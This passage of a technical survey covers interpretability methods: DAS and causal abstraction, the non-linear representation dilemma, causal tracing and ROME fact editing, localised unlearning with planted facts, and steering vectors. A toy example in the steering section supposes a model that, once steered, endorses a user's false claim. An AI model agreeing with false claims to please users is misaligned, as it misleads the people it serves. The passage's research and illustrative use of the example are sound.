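Their simplest example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. The network adds the two activations and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, which total 0.60, so the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which total 1.88, so the output is "true".

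Suppose a researcher believes that the first neuron stores p. Copying its activation from the second run into the first should then make p true and change the answer to "true". But the new total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". If she first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. She can then swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, which gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". Her algorithm was right, but she was wrong to look for p in a single neuron.

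DAS learns a suitable rotation. The researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. For each pair of inputs, they rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates set aside for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. An extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

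Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. One proposed algorithm works out the relation within each pair and then compares the results. Its IIA in the network's first layer reached 100% with DAS, but only 60% with a search over groups of neurons. Another algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single final step, would also solve the task, but its IIA was about 50%, no better than chance. These figures come from the data used to train the rotation, so they show how well a map can fit but not how well it generalises.

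In a second experiment, a perfect IIA score could not show whether a network had stored a relation or only the information needed to compute it. BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for "the first word entails the second" reached 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then learned a second rotation, which split that variable almost perfectly into a part for each word. The network had apparently stored the two words without working out the relation between them. In the pairs-of-objects network, the variable for "same" did not split in this way.

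### When any algorithm fits any network

Network 2 shows how far this problem can go. Suppose one of its early layers holds a, b and c as three separate numbers, and the experimenter proposes a map with the coordinates a + b, b and c. On the input (2, 3, 4), she replaces a + b with 8 and leaves b and c alone. Translating back gives a = 5, since b is still 3. Network 2 adds 3 and 4, then adds 5, and outputs 12, as "a + b first" predicts. The same map works for every other swap, even though the map adds a to b and network 2 never does. Restricting her to rotations would not help, since a rotation can get the same answer with a = 3.5 and b = 4.5.

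At the next layer this no longer works. Once network 2 has replaced b and c with their sum, the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 3) leave it in the same state, with a = 2 and T = 7. If S is patched in from (6, 2, 1), the algorithm predicts 12 for the first input and 11 for the second. The network must give the same answer for both, because its state and the patch are the same, so no map can satisfy both predictions. The false hypothesis can be refuted at this layer because the network no longer holds b and c separately.

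Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a suitable map always exists when there are no such losses. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, as they do in all the examples above.

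Two of the assumptions are easy to accept: the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. A third is that the network solves the task. The other two are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep the required information, if one ignores rounding, and cite evidence that trained models nearly do. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

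A map can exist without training being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could, using reversible neural networks as maps. They first repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the relations within each pair had appeared mainly in the early layers, but with the flexible maps they appeared in every layer, so the experiment no longer pointed to a particular location. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%. The IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they think is probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

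They then studied *indirect object identification* in language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second, and it outputs the other name.

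With flexible maps, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models because, with random weights, they cannot do the task, so the problem is wider than the proof shows. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, less accurately than before. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, whereas a rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

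Researchers who allow only linear maps, such as rotations, may miss variables stored in other ways, while those who allow any map can make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older, unresolved argument over how complex a probe should be. They are inclined to think the Pythia results favour linear storage, but admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these simpler maps may have been learning part of the task.

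### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a loose enough definition of computation, physical systems carry out computations that nobody would seriously attribute to them. The usual reply was that the system's causal structure must match the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues' result is a stronger challenge because causal abstraction already requires that match.

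In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the two match under intervention. Even a contrived translation gives an experimenter real control. For example, the strange map for network 2 let her set "a + b" to 8 and get 12.

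Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. People usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a variant of the task, and seldom want an explanation for only a fixed list of inputs. In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can say whether the pairs match, meaning that both are "same" or both are "different". The proposed algorithm is that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If that is what she does, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the algorithm did not describe what she had learned.

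The same test applies to network 2. In the first section's example, both networks trained on numbers from 1 to 5 and could not store an intermediate value above 10. The contrived map makes "a + b first" fit network 2 perfectly on those numbers. Someone who trusted that account could control the network on familiar inputs, but would expect the limit to apply to a + b. She would predict 11 for (8, 7, 1) and 16 for (1, 7, 8). Network 2 outputs 16 and 11, so it fails on the second input rather than the first.

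This reply makes claims of explanation falsifiable again, but not bare claims of implementation. If a network meets the theorem's assumptions, a suitable map is guaranteed to exist, so a failed search shows only that the researchers did not find it. The claim that an algorithm explains the network can still fail. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences whose names had not appeared in the map's training data, and IIA was low. A researcher who had claimed that the map revealed a general method for choosing names would have had to withdraw the claim.

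A routine test on fresh data is too weak, however. The maps for untrained Pythia models did well on sentences outside their training data, and their weakness showed only when the names were changed. A real test requires specifying in advance which kinds of new input the map must handle. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer no general rule for this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between systems and tasks. They favour algorithms encoded in a form "native to how the system works", since these are more likely to carry over to new inputs, and they think linear maps may be a partial guide to which encodings are native. They know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way.

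They also understate the practical relevance of the triviality result by reporting that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the flexible maps were close to perfect for other algorithms and reached 100% on untrained language models.

Refutation is also harder when an algorithm fits a network imperfectly. Suppose a network follows the pairs-of-objects algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that included this exception would fit better. Geiger, Harding and Icard still see reasons to prefer the simpler one, because it lets us describe the exception as the network's mistake and may predict more. This is sensible, but it weakens the refutation test unless researchers limit how many exceptions they allow. Without a limit, anyone can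 defend a favourite algorithm by attributing its failures to mistakes by the network.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Researchers who accept linear maps have also criticised DAS. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a patch along one direction in activation space can produce the expected behaviour even when the network doesn't use that direction.

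Their example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units. The first unit holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second unit is always 0, though each 1 added to it would raise the output by 2. The third unit holds x and passes it to the output. An input of 1 produces the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5).

Patching either the first or the second unit alone from the second run into the first run doesn't change the output. But patching along the diagonal between these units changes the activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing x with 5 would give the same output, so the experimenter may conclude that the diagonal stores x. Yet the third unit, which normally carries x to the output, still holds 1. The patch used variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second,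 which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit research had identified attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal. It had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between them. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the signal.

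They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would remove the preference and more would reverse it. Patching the MLP direction reduced it by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened it. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

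IIA would have given some reason to suspect the MLP direction, which changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that IIA is too coarse a measure, because several components often carry the same signal and three effects of that size could together change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that intuitive, desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

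Makelov and colleagues had conceded something close to the first point in a footnote about the three-unit network. Rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the diagonal the direction that carries x, so nothing in the mathematics makes the original description the right one. They add that in GPT-2 a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Their verdict therefore depends on treating those components as meaningful units, which seems reasonable when the whole MLP layer has no helpful effect and a single direction within it appears to have a large one. Both sides could accept the algorithm-level claim that GPT-2 tracks the position of the repeated name, but it took component-level evidence to raise doubts about where in the model this happens.

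### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests begin with a proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what that interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their procedure creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. It then compares internal activity to see whether a network is more similar to its own variant or to the other network. If neither is consistently more similar, the procedure treats the two networks as equivalent. The comparison measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into the other's, so it assumes linear storage, much as DAS does.

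Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Pairs within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit research, which had found one shared circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different, consistent one in Pythia. Some pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva can only suggest why.

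Sun and Toneva infer that a researcher could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times larger. The earlier research found that larger Pythia models need more components for this task even when the interpretation stays the same, so the shared interpretation does not identify the larger model's circuit and saves less work than it seems to. To make the variants for this experiment, they also had to know which components lay outside each circuit.

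The answer also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Sun and Toneva use the term "interpretations" because they found that defining algorithms without choosing a level of abstraction gives pathological results when testing whether two algorithms are equivalent. Networks 1 and 2 are equivalent if the interpretation is "adds three numbers", but not if it includes the order of addition. Only the finer comparison would help an engineer edit either network.

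## Whether locating a stored fact helps to edit or remove it

Researchers have tested many times since 2022 whether locating a stored fact helps to edit or remove it. The answer depends on how they locate the fact, and on whether they only want a new answer or want the old one permanently removed. The engineer in the earlier example had to know where network 1 stored the sum of its first two numbers to make it count them double. Facts in a language model seem to call for the same approach. A model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights, so an engineer who found those weights should know where to write "Paris" instead, or what to remove.

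### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". They developed *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to find the internal states that matter most when a model recalls the object. It compares three runs on the same prompt:

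1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one clean activation h back in its place, then let the model finish.

The *indirect effect* of h is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the correct object o:

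IE(h) = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points at the subject's last token, and attention only 1.6.

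They also restored states in the low layers while holding the MLP layers at their corrupted values, and most of the benefit disappeared. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This is an algorithm-level claim that also specifies locations. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could equally well store any given fact, which became important later.

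### Writing a new fact into one layer

Tracing only examines activations, so Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing weights. Their method, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as an associative memory. W maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector Wk, which represents the information retrieved about it.

To replace "Seattle" with "Paris", ROME first finds the key k\*. It runs the model on a set of short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the input to W at the last token. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's own output. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", since the Space Needle should remain a tower. No weights have changed so far. The last step changes W:

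Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur and how they overlap. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\* and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible.

A ROME edit can spill over to other subjects whose keys are similar, as a small example shows. The keys are pairs of numbers, the values are single numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The matrix W = (5, 7) returns 5 for the key (1, 0) and 7 for the key (0, 1). To make the first key return 9, ROME computes Λ = 4 and adds (4, 0) to W, which gives (9, 7). The second key still returns 7, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the first, now returns 11 instead of 8.6.

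On a standard benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit and 99.6% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. On harder tests, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and did not change answers about other subjects, whereas earlier methods did only one or the other.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The description of a weight matrix as an associative memory applied without change, but the researchers had to try the edit on Mamba's matrices to find out where it worked.

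### Tracing effects and edit success

ROME's success is evidence that tracing found the right place to edit only if edits elsewhere work less well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, for each of 652 facts that it already completed correctly.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, based on tracing results averaged over many facts. Tracing often located individual facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. If the best layer to edit is the one where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing locates there.

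To compare facts, Hase and colleagues rescaled the indirect effect so that 0 means restoring the state did nothing and 1 means it brought back the original probability. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring a state that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false object, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.8 would score 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

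At layer 6 the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Known in advance | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Layer edited only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

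ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Much of the 94.7% of variance explained therefore probably comes from that one bad layer, and little variation was left for tracing to predict. This makes the robustness checks stronger evidence than the headline figures. The result held when the researchers scored edits on paraphrases or on neighbouring facts, and when they changed the dataset, the model, or the localisation method.

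They also tried versions of the editing problem that might suit tracing better. For example, GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain. Besides replacing "Spain" with "Sweden", they made "Spain" less likely, made it more likely, or replaced it with the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject. In a final version, Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to answer "Spain" anyway. They tested every version with four editing methods. Knowing the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. That version is the closest to tracing and has little practical use, and even there, always choosing an early-to-middle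 layer would have worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will best alter the output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. They summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle layers, though Hase and colleagues find the idea surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does serious damage.

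They still credit tracing with helping to show that MLP layers and the last token of the subject are good places to edit. Coarse localisation, averaged over many facts, was therefore useful, but finer localisation of individual facts was not. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Current editing practice fits this reading. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream methods descended from ROME edit early MLP layers by default and differ in how they calculate the change. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two leading methods broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits, while 10,000 edits calculated together still worked. Liu and colleagues then derived a sequential update that is mathematically equivalent to calculating all the edits together. They did not look for a better place to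 make the edits.

### Fact lookup and answer extraction

Unlearning is a harder test than editing because the model must do more than stop giving the old answer to the old question. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing fails here because it measures only how much a component affects the output. They start from earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages. In *fact lookup*, some MLP layers add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In *attribute extraction*, later components select the information relevant to the question and turn it into an answer.

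The difference matters when another process also reads the stored value. Suppose network 1 has a second output that uses S, the stored sum, to report whether a + b is greater than 8. To count the first two numbers double, an engineer can double S where the network stores it, or only where the final addition reads it. Both edits change the answer on (2, 3, 4) from 9 to 14. The first also changes the second output from "no" to "yes", because S is now 10. The second edit leaves S at 5, so the second output stays at "no". Similarly, an edit to how a language model extracts a fact can leave the old fact available to any other process that reads it.

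Guo and colleagues studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where its accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, where a probe wasn't practical, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, which they labelled the extraction stage. They then chose the MLP layers with the largest effect on the answer through those components. They fine-tuned the models to give new answers, changing only the chosen layers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by other localisation methods or at random, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

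When the researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, edits to the lookup layers beat the other methods at producing the new answer by more than 40%. The researchers also ran a *relearning test*, in which they retrained each edited model on some of the forgotten facts and checked whether the others came back. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also showed that early layers still represented the old sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by tracing.

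The relearning figures come from a single task, with sets of 16 or 64 athletes. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport, the test was uninformative, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can guess the rest. With the more varied facts, models relearned hardly anything under any method. The probe results are also not fully independent, because probes had helped to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and they held for both kinds of facts, although the advantage was much smaller when the researchers changed every athlete in one sport.

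Guo and colleagues present their findings as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but the two papers agree about causal tracing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The papers disagree about whether better localisation can help. Guo and colleagues' case that it can rests mainly on an algorithm-level claim, that the model looks the fact up before it extracts the answer. This claim predicts that an edit to extraction will fail when someone asks in another way, and the researchers used it to decide what to look for. They still needed a component-level claim to carry out the edit, but a fairly coarse one, which identified whole MLP layers rather than particular neurons, was enough. When causal tracing was restricted to MLP layers, so that it chose among the same kind of component, the resulting edits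 still allowed much of the forgotten information to return. In the first section's terms, tracing found causal relevance, but the successful edits also depended on causal role.

### Facts planted in known weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) extended Hase and colleagues' question to unlearning. They ran controlled experiments to test whether an update is effective because it is confined to selected parameters. They found that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters, which contradicts a central assumption of localised unlearning.

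In all the experiments so far, nobody knew where the models really stored their facts, so a failed localised edit could mean either that location doesn't matter or that the researchers had the wrong location. Comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the model would store the facts before it learned them.

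The researchers took OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and, without changing the architecture, continued training them on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 fictional people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. They then used three groups as people to forget and three as people to remember.

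Boglioni and colleagues tested whether each unlearning method changed the right weights more than others. They scored every weight by how much the method changed it. *Localisation precision* is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. SimNPO doesn't try to locate anything, but two methods that do were no more precise, even within the parts of the model they could edit.

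For comparison, they built an oracle, a simple unlearning method that was given the locations of the facts in the weights and could change only those weights. Its precision of 0.915 follows from this design and doesn't show that it unlearned better. Judged by the models' answers alone, SimNPO forgot nearly as well as the oracle and harmed general abilities only slightly more. The gap was clearer after they trained the models further on other personal data, when the oracle's model leaked the fewest of the forgotten addresses.

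SimNPO, however, resisted this test as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex, one of the two methods that try to locate facts, leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, although it leaked heavily elsewhere. The oracle and the other methods also used different unlearning objectives, so the oracle's advantage may not come entirely from the location.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts, but asked whether the true location is the best place to make a change. They injected synthetic facts into the language model Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights and built a locator to find them. The locator scored 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then unlearned each of 36 facts in two ways, by changing the model's own weights and by training a small set of extra weights, called *LoRA*.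 LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The place where a fact was stored matched the better intervention for only 17, about the rate expected by chance.

It is easy to read too much into the figure of 17. If half the facts went in through each set of weights, as the paired design suggests, and LoRA won 35 times, the number of matches had to be 17 or 19. The experiment shows that one intervention was better almost regardless of where the fact was, which resembles Hase and colleagues' result that a good layer was good for nearly every fact.

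Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of changing them. For each group of weights g, their score is

score(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to knowledge and behaviour that should stay, N is the predicted change in unrelated behaviour, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one group has F = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and N = 2, and another has F = 6, R = 1, P = 2 and N = 1. The first contributes more to forgetting but scores only about 1.5, while the second scores about 4. Unlearning changes the model's weights, which can make component maps outdated, so their full method can also revise its choice partway through.

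They tried this method on Boglioni and colleagues' models. With two common unlearning objectives, it beat the chosen competitors on average in all six comparisons. With a third objective, several methods that keep their first choice of weights did better overall. In one analysis, a narrow lead reversed when they repeated the runs with new random seeds. So the case against relying on storage location is stronger than the case for this method.

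### Knowledge that shares structure

Damage to other knowledge may depend less on where a fact is stored than on how much its representation overlaps with others, which researchers call *entanglement*. In the tiny memory above, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) were entangled, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) were not. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether greater entanglement makes unlearning more harmful.

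They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles could change only these components, and the model had to process some of the other articles without them. This phase made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training across the six models. The longer it lasted, the more the models separated biology from other topics in their final layer, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

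Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the methods, the damage to the most separated models was about a quarter of the damage to the most entangled one. Under the third, it was 1.3 times lower, and the differences between models were within the range of error. One model was an exception under one method, doing about as well as much more separated models.

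Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the only cause, because their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too. Localisation is an obvious candidate, since the procedure was originally designed to concentrate knowledge of a topic in a few chosen weights. The unlearning methods benefited without any information about where the knowledge was stored. Keeping a subject in a compact, separate place may therefore help unlearning even if the engineer doesn't know where that place is.

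### Whether the three 2026 results conflict

The LACUNA result favours changing the weights that hold a fact, while *Storage Is Not Strategy* warns against assuming that those weights are the best ones to change. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments measured. Qian and colleagues scored a model at the end of unlearning, by how much it had forgotten minus the damage done. On a similar measure, SimNPO, despite having almost no precision, came close to Boglioni and colleagues' oracle, so both results suggest that an engineer can suppress an answer from many places in the model. The oracle's advantage appeared mainly when the researchers tried to restore the facts.

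Qian and colleagues leave tests against stronger attacks to future work. Such tests matter here because LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged. If a fact is stored in those weights, training LoRA to suppress it may hide the fact without removing it. A relearning test on the same 36 facts would show whether LoRA still does best. Until someone runs one, the claim that true storage locations give more lasting removal rests mainly on the oracle results, which had exceptions.

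The entanglement result is compatible with both. It concerns damage to other knowledge, which Qian and colleagues' score is also meant to predict. It also gives a reason why the weights most involved in a fact can be bad ones to change, since they may be heavily involved in other things too.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the layers where facts about people were mainly stored also shared the least with visual processing, of the parts they compared. They fine-tuned models that handle images and text on facts about particular people, then set out to remove the facts about some of them. Causal tracing on one model pointed to MLP layers in its early-to-middle part. To check that these layers stored the facts and didn't merely pass them on, the researchers copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying only the MLP weights restored about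 80% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the information stored in the two sets of weights partly overlaps. Confining the removal updates to the MLP layers reduced collateral damage, though a second component of the method, which trained the model to keep describing clothes and backgrounds correctly, also helped. Tracing was useful here as one of three tests, another of which directly measured overlap with visual processing.

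### Planted facts and naturally learned ones

Planted facts probably differ from natural ones in ways that favour localisation. Boglioni and colleagues' training mixture contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about 1,200 fictional people, who therefore took up about 44% of it. Few facts in ordinary training data are repeated nearly as much. The assigned weights were also scattered randomly across most of the network. Training without such restrictions could concentrate a fact in certain layers, spread it more widely, or store several copies of it.

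Training could write the planted fact only to its assigned weights, but answering a question about it involves the whole network. This may be another reason why an engineer can suppress an answer without changing those weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised.

Ko and colleagues' facts are an intermediate case because the researchers added them by fine-tuning but did not assign them to particular weights in advance. Most of what the models learned still ended up in MLP layers. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on natural knowledge. It locates "concept vectors", parts of the weights that encode specific concepts, in two existing open-source models. Standard unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas removing a vector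 directly also removed the associated knowledge and made the model harder to attack. The planted experiments found a similar difference between suppression and removal. But the paper's benchmark includes only concepts for which researchers could identify a vector, so it can't show how much of a model's knowledge can be localised.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start. They would then know where the model learned that data because they chose the weights, and would not have to infer it from tracing.

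## Steering a model with claims about what it represents

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations without changing its weights. It relies on a claim of the form "the model represents X along this direction", which is a function-level claim plus a rough location. If such a claim is enough for a reliable edit, many edits won't need an explanation of the circuit.

### Making a steering vector

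The usual recipe starts from pairs of texts that differ in the concept. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). They recorded the residual stream a at one layer for each answer and averaged the differences over n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [ a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻) ]

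To steer the model on a new prompt, they replaced its activation h at that layer with h + λv. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ suppresses the behaviour.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, where the first tracks politeness and the second tracks agreement with the user. Activations average (5, 3) for polite replies and (2, 1) for blunt ones, so the difference between them is v = (3, 2). A new prompt produces (2, 1), and adding v turns it into (5, 3). The reply becomes more polite, but agreement also rises from 1 to 3 because the polite examples agreed with the user more. If a later component Q makes the model endorse the user's claim whenever the second number exceeds 2, the model will endorse a false claim that it would have rejected without v. Adding half of v gives (3.5, 2), which avoids the endorsement but produces only half the increase in politeness.

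An engineer could fix this by choosing polite and blunt replies that agree with the user equally often, so that v is (3, 0) and the second number stays at 1. But v could still trigger the endorsement, even though it now represents only politeness. Suppose Q triggers the endorsement when the sum of the two numbers exceeds 5. Adding v brings the first number to 5, which makes the sum 6.

| Vector added | New activation | Q reads the second number (limit 2) | Q reads the sum (limit 5) |
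|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1, no endorsement | 3, no endorsement |
| (3, 2) | (5, 3) | 3, endorses | 8, endorses |
| (3, 0) | (5, 1) | 1, no endorsement | 6, endorses |
| (3, −3) | (5, −2) | −2, no endorsement | 3, no endorsement |

An engineer who knew what Q reads could add (3, −3), as long as nothing else depends on the second number. Someone who knew only the politeness direction would have no reason to choose that vector.

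Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a ready-made direction for each feature. Engineers commonly set a feature's activation to a chosen value α and leave the rest of the model's activation unchanged. This adds (α − z)w to the model's activation, where z is the feature's current activation and w is its direction. The method requires no contrasting examples, but somebody has to work out what the feature represents.

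### Character traits and awareness of being tested

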